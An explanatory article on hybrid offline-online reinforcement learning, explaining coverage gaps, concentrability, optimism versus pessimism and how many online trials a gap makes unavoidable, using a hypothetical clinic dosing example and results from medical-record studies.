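# Hybrid offline-online reinforcement learning and the exploration it still requires

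## Learning from records and learning by trial

Hybrid reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system on two sources of experience: a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, and a limited number of new trials in which the system makes the decisions itself. Reinforcement learning in general is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, without labelled right answers, how to act over a series of steps. It has succeeded in board games, video games, robot control and the training of language models. The program usually learns by trial and error. Errors are harmless in a video game but can harm people on a hospital ward or a public road, so researchers have long wanted to replace as many trials as possible with records of past decisions.

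### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a hospital wants a program to set the daily dose of a blood thinner. Each morning the program receives the patient's latest clotting test result and a few other facts, such as kidney function, and picks a low or high dose. If the next test falls in the safe range, the program earns one point. Treatment lasts ten days.

The *state* is what the program observes, the *action* is the dose, and the *reward* is the point. One patient's course of treatment is an *episode*, and its length, here ten, is the *horizon*, H. This setup is an episodic Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, apart from chance, tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and dose. If last week's doses also matter, the state has to include them.

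A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its *value* in a state is the total reward it collects on average from there to the end of the episode. The *critic*, or Q-function, estimates something narrower: the total reward to expect if the patient gets this particular dose this morning and the policy takes over from tomorrow. In symbols,

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s')\right],$$

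where $h$ is the day, $\pi$ the policy, $s$ the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $V$ the value and $s'$ the next state.

The critic is usually a neural network. It is trained on recorded steps drawn from a *replay buffer*, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In Q-learning, the classic version, training moves the critic's estimate for each step slightly towards the reward received plus the critic's highest estimate for any action in the next state. That action can be one that nobody has ever taken in that state, which causes many problems.

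### Two ways of getting data

In online learning, the program doses real patients and adjusts its policy as results come in. It must balance exploration (trying unfamiliar actions to learn their consequences) against exploitation (repeating actions already known to work well). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes this as the central tension of the field.

In offline learning, the program learns from old patient charts and treats no one until training is over. The doctors who wrote the prescriptions in those charts are the *behaviour policy*, the source of the decisions in the data. Many algorithms fall between offline and online learning because they store their own earlier experience in a replay buffer and reuse it while still collecting more.

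The charts show what followed the doses that doctors chose. If no doctor ever gave the high dose to patients with weak kidneys, the charts contain no evidence about it, good or bad. Where such a missing combination matters for the goal, the record has a *coverage gap*. (The number that theorists use for coverage, concentrability, compares how often a target policy would visit a state and action with how often the data contain them.)

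### Optimism and pessimism

When a learner has seen an action only a few times, it can use either a high or a low estimate of the action's value. Choosing actions by their high estimates is called *optimism*, and it leads the learner to try untested actions. *Pessimism* uses the low estimates instead, which keeps the learner close to the actions in the data.

The one-day version of the dosing problem is enough to show the difference. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, put an interval around the average reward of each action, reaching

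$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to either side, where $K$ is the number of actions, $n$ the number of times the action appears in the data so far, and $\delta$ a small tolerated chance of error. Say the charts hold 400 low doses with an average reward of 0.70 and four high doses with an average of 0.50, and set $\delta$ to 0.05. The interval for the low dose runs from about 0.63 to 0.77. For the high dose it runs from −0.18 to 1.18, wider than the whole range of possible rewards. The optimist compares upper ends and gives the high dose; the pessimist compares lower ends and gives the low one. If the average for the high dose stayed at 0.50, the optimist would give it to 22 more patients before going back.

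Problems with more steps work the same way. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes an online algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state and action, and an offline one that subtracts a penalty. Both the bonus and the penalty reflect statistical uncertainty, so they are large where data are scarce.

The sign depends on where the data come from because a learner can correct an optimistic error only by collecting new data. Online, it tries the overrated action, sees poor results and lowers its estimate. Offline, it can't test the action, so the error carries over into the finished policy. Pessimistic errors can persist even when the learner can collect data, because it won't try a good action again if the action looks bad after four observations.

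The case for offline pessimism is a little less clear-cut than this suggests. Sentenac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the two rules have the same worst-case performance on a fixed dataset, up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism does better on finer measures, including comparison with the policy that produced the data. That comparison matters in practice because the old policy is often still in use, and people don't want its replacement to perform worse.

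When a learner has both recorded data and a budget of new trials, neither optimism nor pessimism is always the right rule. If the data cover every action well except one and only one round remains, an optimist spends that round on the unknown action, with no later round in which to use what it learns. Over many rounds, the pessimist does worse if the good action is the one that is rare in the data. Sentenac and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that shifts from pessimism towards optimism as rounds accumulate. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues against such a gradual shift and for choosing each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one.

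### The hope that records would replace trials

Concerns about the safety of exploration predate most of these methods. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among five research problems about accidents. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop on an electrical outlet. They argued that exploration is dangerous because it means taking actions whose consequences the learner does not understand well. Common exploration methods at the time chose actions at random or gave untried actions optimistic values, and neither approach accounted for danger. More coherent exploration could be even more dangerous, because consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than acting at random.

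Engineers could often prevent catastrophes with a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected this to fail once systems grew too complex for anyone to list every possible catastrophe in advance. They considered several alternatives, including simulation, human checks on risky actions, free exploration inside a region known to be safe, and learning from demonstrations. They suggested that a learner given expert examples of near-optimal behaviour might not need to explore at all, or might at least stay close to a baseline policy. In discussing simulation, however, they wrote that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation.

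By 2020, the hope of learning to make decisions from stored data had become a research programme. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) called reinforcement learning's reliance on online interaction one of the biggest obstacles to its adoption, since collecting data this way is expensive in some fields and dangerous in others. In health care, for example, clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients and would not allow a partly trained one to do so, so treatment histories might be the only way to train it. They suggested that decision-making systems might learn from large stored datasets, as image recognition systems had.

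The main reservation, raised in the same article, is that an offline algorithm cannot explore. If the data never show the high-reward part of the problem, the algorithm may have no way to find it. Levine and colleagues said they could do nothing about this and would assume adequate coverage for the rest of the article. They added in a footnote that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

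They also described a problem that remains even when every recorded decision is right. If a policy trained to copy those decisions errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states it was trained on, the best general bound on its mistakes per episode grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to states absent from the records, where it may keep making mistakes. If the policy can also act for itself, and an expert labels the states it reaches with the right decisions, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. For ten days and a 1 per cent error rate, leaving constants aside, the first bound is one mistake per patient and the second is one per ten patients.

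Most of the field has since adopted both sources. A survey passage in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as settled that dataset quality limits what offline methods can achieve, and that pretrained policies therefore need online fine-tuning. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, call pretraining followed by reinforcement learning the predominant approach in areas from language modelling to robotics. Online fine-tuning brings back exploration, but the agent begins with what it learned in pretraining.

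### Three settings under similar names

The phrase "offline data plus online trials" covers at least three arrangements, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

In *hybrid learning* proper, the learner keeps using the dataset as it collects new data. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version. In each round, the learner acts on its current best policy, adds the new steps to its data, and refits the critic on old and new data together. New episodes must begin where the environment normally begins, so the learner cannot choose to start from an informative state. Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, load the dataset into the replay buffer of a standard optimistic algorithm before running it.

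*Offline-to-online fine-tuning* carries a trained agent, consisting of a policy and sometimes a critic, into online learning. The dataset may or may not be kept. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods still use it throughout fine-tuning, which storage limits, privacy rules or licences can rule out. They write the training data as a mixture with a share $\rho$ of offline steps; in fine-tuning without retention, $\rho$ is zero. The hospital's program would then keep whatever it had learned from the charts but have no further access to them. "Staying close to the past" can therefore mean staying close to the pretrained policy or to the dataset. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates these two kinds of stability, which can differ because a policy trained on a record may do better or worse than the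 record. Fine-tuning also has a characteristic failure, a drop in performance soon after online learning begins.

The third arrangement gives the learner *access to a reference policy*. In *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the learner can query the reference policy's action in any state, run that policy for any number of episodes, or run a different policy. On the ward, the reference policy is an experienced doctor who is still available to consult. Unlike a fixed set of charts, the doctor can supply new cases for as long as the budget lasts. More cases make the estimates more precise, but they provide no information about a dose that the doctor never gives.

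Authors use the names inconsistently. Sentenac and colleagues use "offline-to-online" for a learner that keeps its data and must earn reward in every round, and reserve "hybrid" for work that seeks a good policy from as few samples as possible. It is safer to distinguish the settings by what the learner retains once the online trials begin.

### Residual exploration

*Residual exploration* means the online trials an algorithm still needs, after making the best possible use of the offline data, to learn about actions those data cover poorly. On the ward, if the high dose might be better for patients with weak kidneys but the charts have no record of its effect on them, some of these patients have to receive it before anyone can know whether it is better.

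A theoretical result by Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, comes close to measuring this quantity. They allow the dataset to miss a share $\sigma$ of the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit, weighted by how often it would visit them. Their algorithm then runs two policies online, one that imitates the dataset and one that explores what the dataset misses. The number of online trials may need to grow only in proportion to $\sigma$, with purely online learning as the case where $\sigma$ is 1. If one in twenty patient-days under the best treatment policy would involve combinations missing from the charts, $\sigma$ is 0.05. Nobody can read that figure off the charts, however, because it depends on the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

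Random noise in the actions is different, although papers often call it exploration too. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability, say 10 per cent, and the apparently best action otherwise. With two doses, half of the random picks are the dose the program would have given anyway, and many of the others repeat what the charts already show. Noise can also miss the gap. If the informative treatment is four high doses in a row where the program prefers low ones, the chance of producing it in any given four days is one in 160,000.

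In *avoidable exploration*, the program tries poorly covered actions because of an error that a better learning method would not make. Suppose the charts show that a certain kind of patient stays in the safe range almost every day on the low dose. The high dose can then improve on it very little, whatever its effects, so there is no need to try it. A critic that has extrapolated badly may still rate the high dose far above the low one, and the program will then try it on real patients.

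A finished policy can also give the wrong dose, long after learning has stopped. The harm to the patient may be the same as from an exploratory dose, but eliminating exploration would not have prevented it. Amodei and colleagues also treated safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar conditions as separate problems.

How far hybrid learning can go where mistakes hurt people depends on how much exploration is still needed after learning from a given record. It also depends on whether most of the danger comes from this residual exploration, or from avoidable exploration and policies that have stopped learning.

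## What a coverage gap is and why records have them

How much exploration remains after offline learning depends on which decisions the record contains and how often each appears. A small invented clinic log illustrates how theorists measure this. The clinic gives each patient one dose of a drug and scores the result between 0 and 1. Type B patients, say those with weak kidneys, make up one in twenty, and the rest are type A.

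| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 600 | 300 | 50 | 950 |
| Type B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Medium is the best dose for type A. We assume that future patients arrive in the same proportions and that the log's frequencies are the doctors' true prescribing rates.

### Concentrability

The usual measure of coverage is *single-policy concentrability*, written $C^\star$. It compares the data with the choices of the best possible policy, $\pi^\star$:

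$$C^\star = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the best policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ on day $h$. The denominator is the probability of the same combination in the offline data. $C^\star$ is the largest ratio among the combinations that the best policy uses.

The clinic makes one decision per patient, so there is one ratio for each type. The best policy gives the medium dose to all type A patients, who are 95 per cent of the total. Type A patients given the medium dose make up 30 per cent of the log, so the first ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the low dose is best for type B, the second ratio is 0.05/0.05, or 1, and $C^\star$ is about 3.2. If the high dose is best for type B, $C^\star$ is infinite, because the log has no type B patients given that dose and the second ratio divides by zero.

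A $C^\star$ of 1 means the doctors already follow the best policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues used $C^\star$ in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) to place datasets on a scale that starts from such expert data. A clinic that picked doses at random would have a $C^\star$ of 3, whichever doses were best.

Earlier theory often required a bound on this ratio for every possible policy. The clinic log does not meet this requirement in either case, because some policy gives type B patients the high dose. According to Chi and colleagues, one benefit of pessimism is that the learner needs data only on the part of the problem that its target policy reaches.

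According to Steier, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when $C^\star$ is infinite. That rules out a guarantee of reaching the best policy, but some improvement may still be possible. Rashidinejad and colleagues show, in the simplest version of the problem, that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy the data cover. The clinic's log covers the policy "medium for type A, low for type B" with a ratio of 3.2, and the 600 type A patients on the low dose show how much room there is to improve. The clinic can't learn from the log whether type B patients would do better on the high dose.

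### Partial concentrability

A maximum is a harsh summary, since a combination that matters for one patient in twenty can make it infinite. Li and colleagues therefore defined a partial version, which sets aside the worst-covered combinations, as long as the best policy would spend no more than a share $\sigma$ of its decisions on them:

$$C^\star(\sigma) = \min_{\mathcal{G}} \max_{(h,s,a)\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{H}\sum_{(h,s,a)\notin\mathcal{G}} d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a) \le \sigma$$

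Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of combinations that remain and $H$ is the horizon. When $\sigma$ is zero, the definition reduces to $C^\star$. Raising $\sigma$ can lower the result but never raise it.

Suppose again that the high dose is best for type B. Setting that combination aside removes exactly 0.05 of the best policy's decisions, so $C^\star(0.05)$ is about 3.2, but $C^\star(\sigma)$ is still infinite for any smaller $\sigma$. If the low dose is best for type B, $C^\star(0.05)$ is also about 3.2. $\sigma$ describes how much the data miss, and $C^\star(\sigma)$ how well they cover the rest. Both appear in the bounds on how many online trials a learner needs.

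In the clinic, $\sigma$ also limits the average loss. A type B patient loses at most one point from a wrong dose, so the loss averaged over all patients is at most 0.05 points. The average doesn't show that all of this loss falls on type B patients.

### Why the log cannot reveal the size of its own gap

The two cases share the same 1,000 records, but the missing high doses are irrelevant in one and make $C^\star$ infinite in the other. The cases differ in how type B patients respond to the high dose, and the log has no data on that. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that people usually don't know a dataset's composition in advance. Their algorithm doesn't need $C^\star$ as an input, and the one by Li and colleagues doesn't need $\sigma$.

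In this example, the best policy can depend on missing combinations for at most 5 per cent of patients, because only type B patients have doses missing from the log. This limit holds because the clinic makes a single decision per patient. Over a ten-day treatment, an untried dose on the first day could lead to conditions that no recorded patient was ever in, and under the best policy a patient might spend the other nine days in those conditions.

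The answer also depends on how finely the clinic describes its patients. If it had never recorded kidney function, the two types would merge into one row of 650 low, 300 medium and 50 high doses. Every dose would appear covered, and $C^\star$ would be about 3.3 with medium as the best single dose, even though type B patients had only ever received the low dose. Very fine descriptions make coverage appear worse, because almost every patient becomes a new state.

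With real records, it is hard to know which description to use. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues sorted intensive-care patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points, and the resulting policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time.

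### Untried actions, unseen states, thin data and changed environments

Giving the high dose to a type B patient is an untried action in a familiar state. Type B patients keep arriving, so the clinic could test the dose on the next one.

A state that never occurs in the data is harder to learn about. For example, data on a ten-day treatment might include no patient on a fifth consecutive high dose. To reach that state, the learner has to take several poorly covered actions in a row, each with its own risk. A trained policy can also reach unseen states through its own mistakes, which is why errors compound in the bounds that Levine and colleagues describe.

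Coverage is a matter of degree. If one of the 50 type B patients had received the high dose, and that dose were best, $C^\star$ would be 0.05/0.001, or 50, instead of infinity. But a single result is weak evidence and can mislead a learner that picks the action with the highest average. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always earns 0.5, and each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the inferior actions appears once in the data and earns 1, the learner will choose it. For any dataset of 500 records or more, they can construct a problem where the best action fills over 90 per cent of the records and such a learner still loses nearly 0.3 points on average.

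In their proof, Li and colleagues distinguish true gaps, combinations that the data source fails to cover, from thin data, combinations that it produces too rarely for the sample to give a reliable estimate. A real log may not show which is which. If doctors gave the high dose to one type B patient in a hundred, a log of 50 type B patients would still have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no high doses.

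The environment may also have changed since the data were collected. Suppose the manufacturer doubles the strength of the tablets. The log still contains 600 low doses for type A, and $C^\star$ still comes out at 3.2, but the recorded outcomes no longer apply. This is a shift, not a gap, and concentrability does not detect it. (Papers on offline learning also use "distribution shift" for a difference between the old policy's choices and the new one's in an unchanged environment. $C^\star$ measures only that difference.)

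*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a learned policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if treatment standards change. Dropping old records reduces the second risk but leaves less data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) limited its main analysis of a Korean stroke registry to patients admitted after a 2018 guideline update, which left 44,894 of 129,033 patients.

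### The overlap problem in medical records

Statisticians call coverage *overlap* or *positivity*. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) defines a positivity violation as occurring when a strategy calls for an action in circumstances where clinicians never took it. Very unbalanced data can come close to a violation. Unlike $C^\star$, positivity can be checked without knowing the best policy, because the check applies to a particular proposed strategy.

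A common summary is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of recorded patients who provide usable evidence about the proposed policy. In a 2018 analysis, Gottesman and colleagues put it at a few dozen for a sepsis policy and a cohort of 3,855 patients. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, and on average only 25 patients had received what it recommended at every step. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

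The numbers fall so quickly because every decision has to match. The average stay in the data was 13 four-hour periods. If a policy agrees with the doctors on two decisions out of three, the chance of agreeing 13 times in a row is about half a per cent, or 20 of the 3,855 patients. The patients who did match also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 periods.

Larger and newer records still have this problem. Rhee's registry data had only two decision points per patient, yet the effective sample size was about 94 of the 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent, below the 10 per cent that Rhee treats as the minimum for this kind of evaluation. The most common of the six treatments was given about 35 times as often as the rarest, and Rhee cites earlier work with ratios of up to 6,400 to 1.

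Good medical practice was part of the cause, because more than 80 per cent of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. That left little variation to learn from and little room for improvement. Rhee's learned policy at first seemed slightly better than the doctors. But part of the reward only reflected how ill patients had been on arrival, and after Rhee removed that part, most of the advantage disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Good coverage alone would not have prevented this error in the reward.

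*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) gives several reasons why overlap fails. No record can include every dose on a continuous scale. When a record describes patients by many features (Rhee used 421), few patients closely resemble each other. Some options are missing because of cost, oversight or ethical concerns. With enough doses and features, even a record of random decisions would have gaps. Ethical concerns, by contrast, remove particular actions for a reason.

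### Why careful records omit dangerous actions

Doctors who believe that the high dose would make type B patients bleed don't prescribe it, so their log contains no evidence that it would. Doctors who were mistaken about the danger, or who followed an outdated guideline, would leave the same log. The dataset records states, actions, rewards and next states, but not the doctors' reasons for choosing each action.

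In the sepsis data, the dangerous action was to withhold treatment. Most of the sickest patients received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. The data contained no untreated patients who were very sick, so the algorithm could rate a rare or untried option above treatments with known poor outcomes. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis.

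A pessimistic learner would probably have avoided this mistake, but an optimistic one working from the records of careful people directs its new trials towards the actions those people avoided. This is the best reason to suspect that residual exploration is more dangerous than an ordinary trial.

An option that is missing from the records because of cost or habit may still be quite safe to try. A missing action is a coverage gap only if it is better than what the doctors chose, since the best policy also avoids the actions they were right to avoid. Exploration is dangerous because it means trying actions before anyone knows whether doctors had good reason to avoid them.

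Differences in how doctors treat similar patients can also close gaps without new experiments. Rhee notes that discharge prescriptions for the same kind of stroke varied substantially between the registry's 20 hospitals. If a second clinic routinely gave type B patients the high dose, and its patients were otherwise comparable, its log would supply the missing evidence. Without such variation, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) advise considering only actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate, and policies close to existing practice. This is sensible for a hospital that has only records, but it leaves the gap open.

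### Learning a safety cost from safe records

The omission causes more trouble when the learner has to estimate harm separately from reward. Suppose the clinic adds a safety cost of 1 for a serious bleed and 0 otherwise, and that nobody in the log bled. A cost model that predicts zero for every patient and dose, including the high dose for type B, then fits the data perfectly. The evidence is thin even for the dose type B patients did receive. If the true risk were 6 per cent, a group of 50 patients would still have no bleeds about one time in twenty.

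Research on safe offline learning often assumes that the dataset already includes unsafe behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, defines its task with a dataset that contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) tested their method on simulated robots with a limit on motor force, and took half of the data from a policy that broke the limit. They argue that training on only the safe half would give a worse policy, because many of the high-reward steps are in the unsafe half. Simulated robots can break limits without causing harm, but *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) argues that collecting large numbers of unsafe examples is impractical in driving or robotics,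 and that without them the data do not show which behaviours are unsafe.

Xu and colleagues respond by counting every action outside the data as unsafe. The clinic would then never give type B patients the high dose, even if it was the best one for them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses outside knowledge instead. A language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cautious cost function, which a learned simulator uses to generate unsafe examples. These can supply the warning that the log lacks, but only if somebody already knows the hazard well enough to describe it. If the doctors are wrong about the high dose, a cost function based on their belief will also be wrong.

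## How many online trials a gap makes unavoidable

The number of type B patients who must receive the high dose depends on how precisely the clinic wants to know its effect on them. An average over $n$ results is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a difference of $x$ between two doses takes about $1/x^2$ trials, ignoring constant factors.

Suppose the log were much longer and left only the effect of the high dose on type B patients uncertain. The clinic wants a policy within $\epsilon = 0.01$ points of the best one, averaged over all patients. One patient in twenty is type B, so an average loss of 0.01 means a loss of 0.2 for each type B patient. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 25 high doses, and the clinic must see about 500 patients to get 25 of type B. With no log at all, it would need about $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000 patients. The figure of 500 comes from $\sigma/\epsilon^2$,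 where $\sigma$ is the share of the best policy's decisions that the log misses, here 0.05.

Of those 500 patients, 475 are type A and get a dose the clinic already understands. Theorists count all 500 as online trials, so their numbers measure time and expense well but are only a loose measure of danger.

Most of the theory concerns longer treatments, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ days. A learner without records needs on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's total reward, and no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems. Those problems contain $HS$ choices, one for each state on each day, and the learner has to find the best of $A$ actions in each. Up to $H$ points depend on a choice, so a loss of $\epsilon$ can come from a difference of only $\epsilon/H$ in the chance of success. Detecting that difference takes about $H^2/\epsilon^2$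 trials per action, and multiplying by the $A$ actions and $HS$ choices gives the total number of episodes.

### When every episode counts

Xie and colleagues asked whether access to a good reference policy, such as the experienced doctor on the ward, lowers this number. In their setting, every patient counts as one episode, whether the doctor or the learner chooses the doses. They assumed that the doctor at least sometimes does everything the best policy would do, which makes $C^\star$ finite.

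There are two obvious approaches. The learner can let the doctor treat everyone and then learn pessimistically from the results, which takes on the order of $H^3SC^\star/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small. Or it can ignore the doctor and explore from scratch, at the usual $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. One would expect a mixture to beat both, but Xie and colleagues proved that for $C^\star \geq 2$ every method needs at least on the order of

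$$\frac{H^3 S \min(C^\star, A)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes on some problem. The cheaper of the two pure approaches already achieves this, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a doctor who chooses at random among $K$ doses, where $K$ is the smaller of $C^\star$ and $A$. The best dose is always one of the $K$. Knowing the doctor's habits lets the learner rule out all the other doses, but doesn't help it tell which of the $K$ is best. All $K$ therefore have to be tried in every state, and trials by the doctor and the learner are equally informative.

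If there are two doses, the minimum is 2 for every $C^\star$ of 2 or more, and the doctor doesn't help in the worst case. If there are 25 treatments, as in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues analysed, and $C^\star$ is 3, the doctor cuts the number of episodes to 3/25 of the online figure. But then the learner may as well let the doctor treat every patient. To choose between the two approaches, the learner would need to know whether $C^\star$ is below $A$, and it usually can't know that in advance.

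The same article contains an exception. Suppose the doctor's decisions cover the best policy well up to day $h_\star$, with a ratio of at most $C$, and perhaps not at all afterwards. In half of the episodes, the learner lets the doctor treat the patient until day $h_\star$ and explores optimistically from then on. In the other half, it collects the doctor's early decisions and learns from them pessimistically, using a low estimate of what the remaining days are worth. For small $\epsilon$, this takes on the order of

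$$\frac{H^2 h_\star S C + (H-h_\star)^3 S A C^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. With ten days, the first nine covered at a ratio of 2, and 25 treatments, that is $1{,}900\,S/\epsilon^2$, against $25{,}000\,S/\epsilon^2$ for exploring from scratch. Learning only from the doctor has no guarantee here, because the last day may be missing from the doctor's repertoire. The mixture wins because coverage is uneven, good on most days and poor on one.

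### When the records are free

A hospital's existing charts are data it has already collected. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) counted only online episodes, not offline data like this, and asked for the smallest number that guarantees a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

Their answer rests on a measure they call the offline-to-online concentrability coefficient. For problems small enough to write as a table of states and actions, it is

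$$C_h(T) = \min_{\text{exp}}\, \max_{\pi}\, \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{n_h(s,a) + T\, d_h^{\text{exp}}(s,a)}}{\max\{(V^\star - V^\pi)^2,\ \epsilon^2\}}$$

Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the records contain action $a$ in state $s$ on day $h$, and $T$ is the number of online episodes. The exploration policy, "exp", is expected to add $T\,d_h^{\text{exp}}(s,a)$ observations of the same combination. The numerator measures how uncertain the value of policy $\pi$ remains, and it is large if $\pi$ often uses combinations with few observations from either source. The denominator sets the precision required. The learner can reject a policy that loses two points per patient with only a rough estimate of its value, but for a policy that is nearly the best it needs an estimate accurate to about $\epsilon$. The maximum selects the policy with the largest ratio, and the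 minimum means that the learner uses the exploration policy that makes this largest ratio as small as possible.

The minimum number of online episodes for day $h$ is the smallest $T$ that brings $C_h(T)$ down to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the problem. In the clinic, ignoring type A, the policy that gives type B patients the high dose uses the missing combination for 5 per cent of patients. If the exploration policy also gives every type B patient the high dose, the numerator is $0.05^2/(0.05\,T)$, or $0.05/T$. Bringing this down to $\epsilon^2/\beta$ takes $0.05\,\beta/\epsilon^2$ patients, which is $\beta$ times the earlier $\sigma/\epsilon^2$.

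Wagenmaker and Pacchiano proved lower and upper bounds in terms of this number. For any size of dataset, there are problems on which every algorithm must run at least that many online episodes, summed over the days, to find a good policy reliably. Their algorithm, FTPedel, needs about that many plus a lower-order term, but $\beta$ grows with $H$ in the lower bound and with $H^5$ in the upper one. The number of episodes usually rises in proportion to $\beta$, so for a ten-day treatment the bounds can differ by a factor of 10,000.

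FTPedel starts with a large set of candidate policies. In each round, it collects just enough new data, on top of the records, to estimate the value of every remaining candidate within a set tolerance. It then drops the candidates that are clearly worse than the best one, halves the tolerance and repeats. New trials therefore go to combinations that some remaining candidate would use and that have little coverage in the records. Once FTPedel has dropped every policy that uses a certain dose, it runs no more trials of that dose.

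This is close to the ideal of residual exploration, but it isn't practical. The algorithm must go through the candidate policies one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It also needs an environment in which some policy can reach every relevant kind of situation, and the lower-order term grows if those situations are hard to reach.

#### An example with three states

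Wagenmaker and Pacchiano use a small example to show that combining offline data with online trials can beat using either alone. Each episode starts in the same state and moves to one of two others, where the learner picks one of three actions and the episode ends. In one of these two states, the actions are so similar that telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ trials of each, but the offline data already contains enough trials. In the other, a few trials of each action would be enough regardless of $\epsilon$, but the offline data contains only one of the three actions.

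No method that uses only the records can get its error below the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ on every version of this problem. An online learner without the records needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, nearly all of them for the state with the similar actions. FTPedel needs at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^{8/5}$ episodes. The result holds for $\epsilon$ up to 1/20.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Error from records alone | Episodes, online only | Episodes, records plus FTPedel |
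|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | about 1,600 |
| 0.001 | about 0.03 | 1,000,000 | about 63,000 |

These figures leave out all constants, which can differ from one column to the next.

Even 1,600 episodes is probably far more than the gap itself requires, since each missing action needs only a fixed number of trials. According to Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, the remaining episodes go to learning which actions lead to the situations where data are missing, and they don't know how to avoid this in general. In this example, their method uses most of the 1,600 episodes for that purpose, so a hospital that already knows how type B patients arrive wouldn't need them.

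### Counting what the best policy would miss

The theorem by Li and colleagues uses the share $\sigma$ directly and applies to problems that fit in a table.

Their algorithm divides the online episodes into three equal parts and uses the first to estimate how often any given policy would visit each state and action. It also uses half of the records to estimate how often the data source produces each state-action pair, and treats pairs below a cut-off as absent. It then runs the imitating policy for the second third of the episodes and the exploring policy for the last third. The data from these two policies and the other half of the records go to a pessimistic offline algorithm, which computes the finished policy and is the only stage that uses rewards.

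With high probability the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy if two conditions hold, up to constants and logarithms:

$$K^{\text{on}} \gtrsim \frac{H^3SA\,\min(H\sigma, 1)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad K^{\text{on}} + K^{\text{off}} \gtrsim \frac{H^3S\,C^\star(\sigma)}{\epsilon^2}$$

$K^{\text{on}}$ is the number of online episodes and $K^{\text{off}}$ is the number of recorded ones. $C^\star(\sigma)$ is the coverage ratio after excluding the worst-covered share $\sigma$ of the best policy's decisions.

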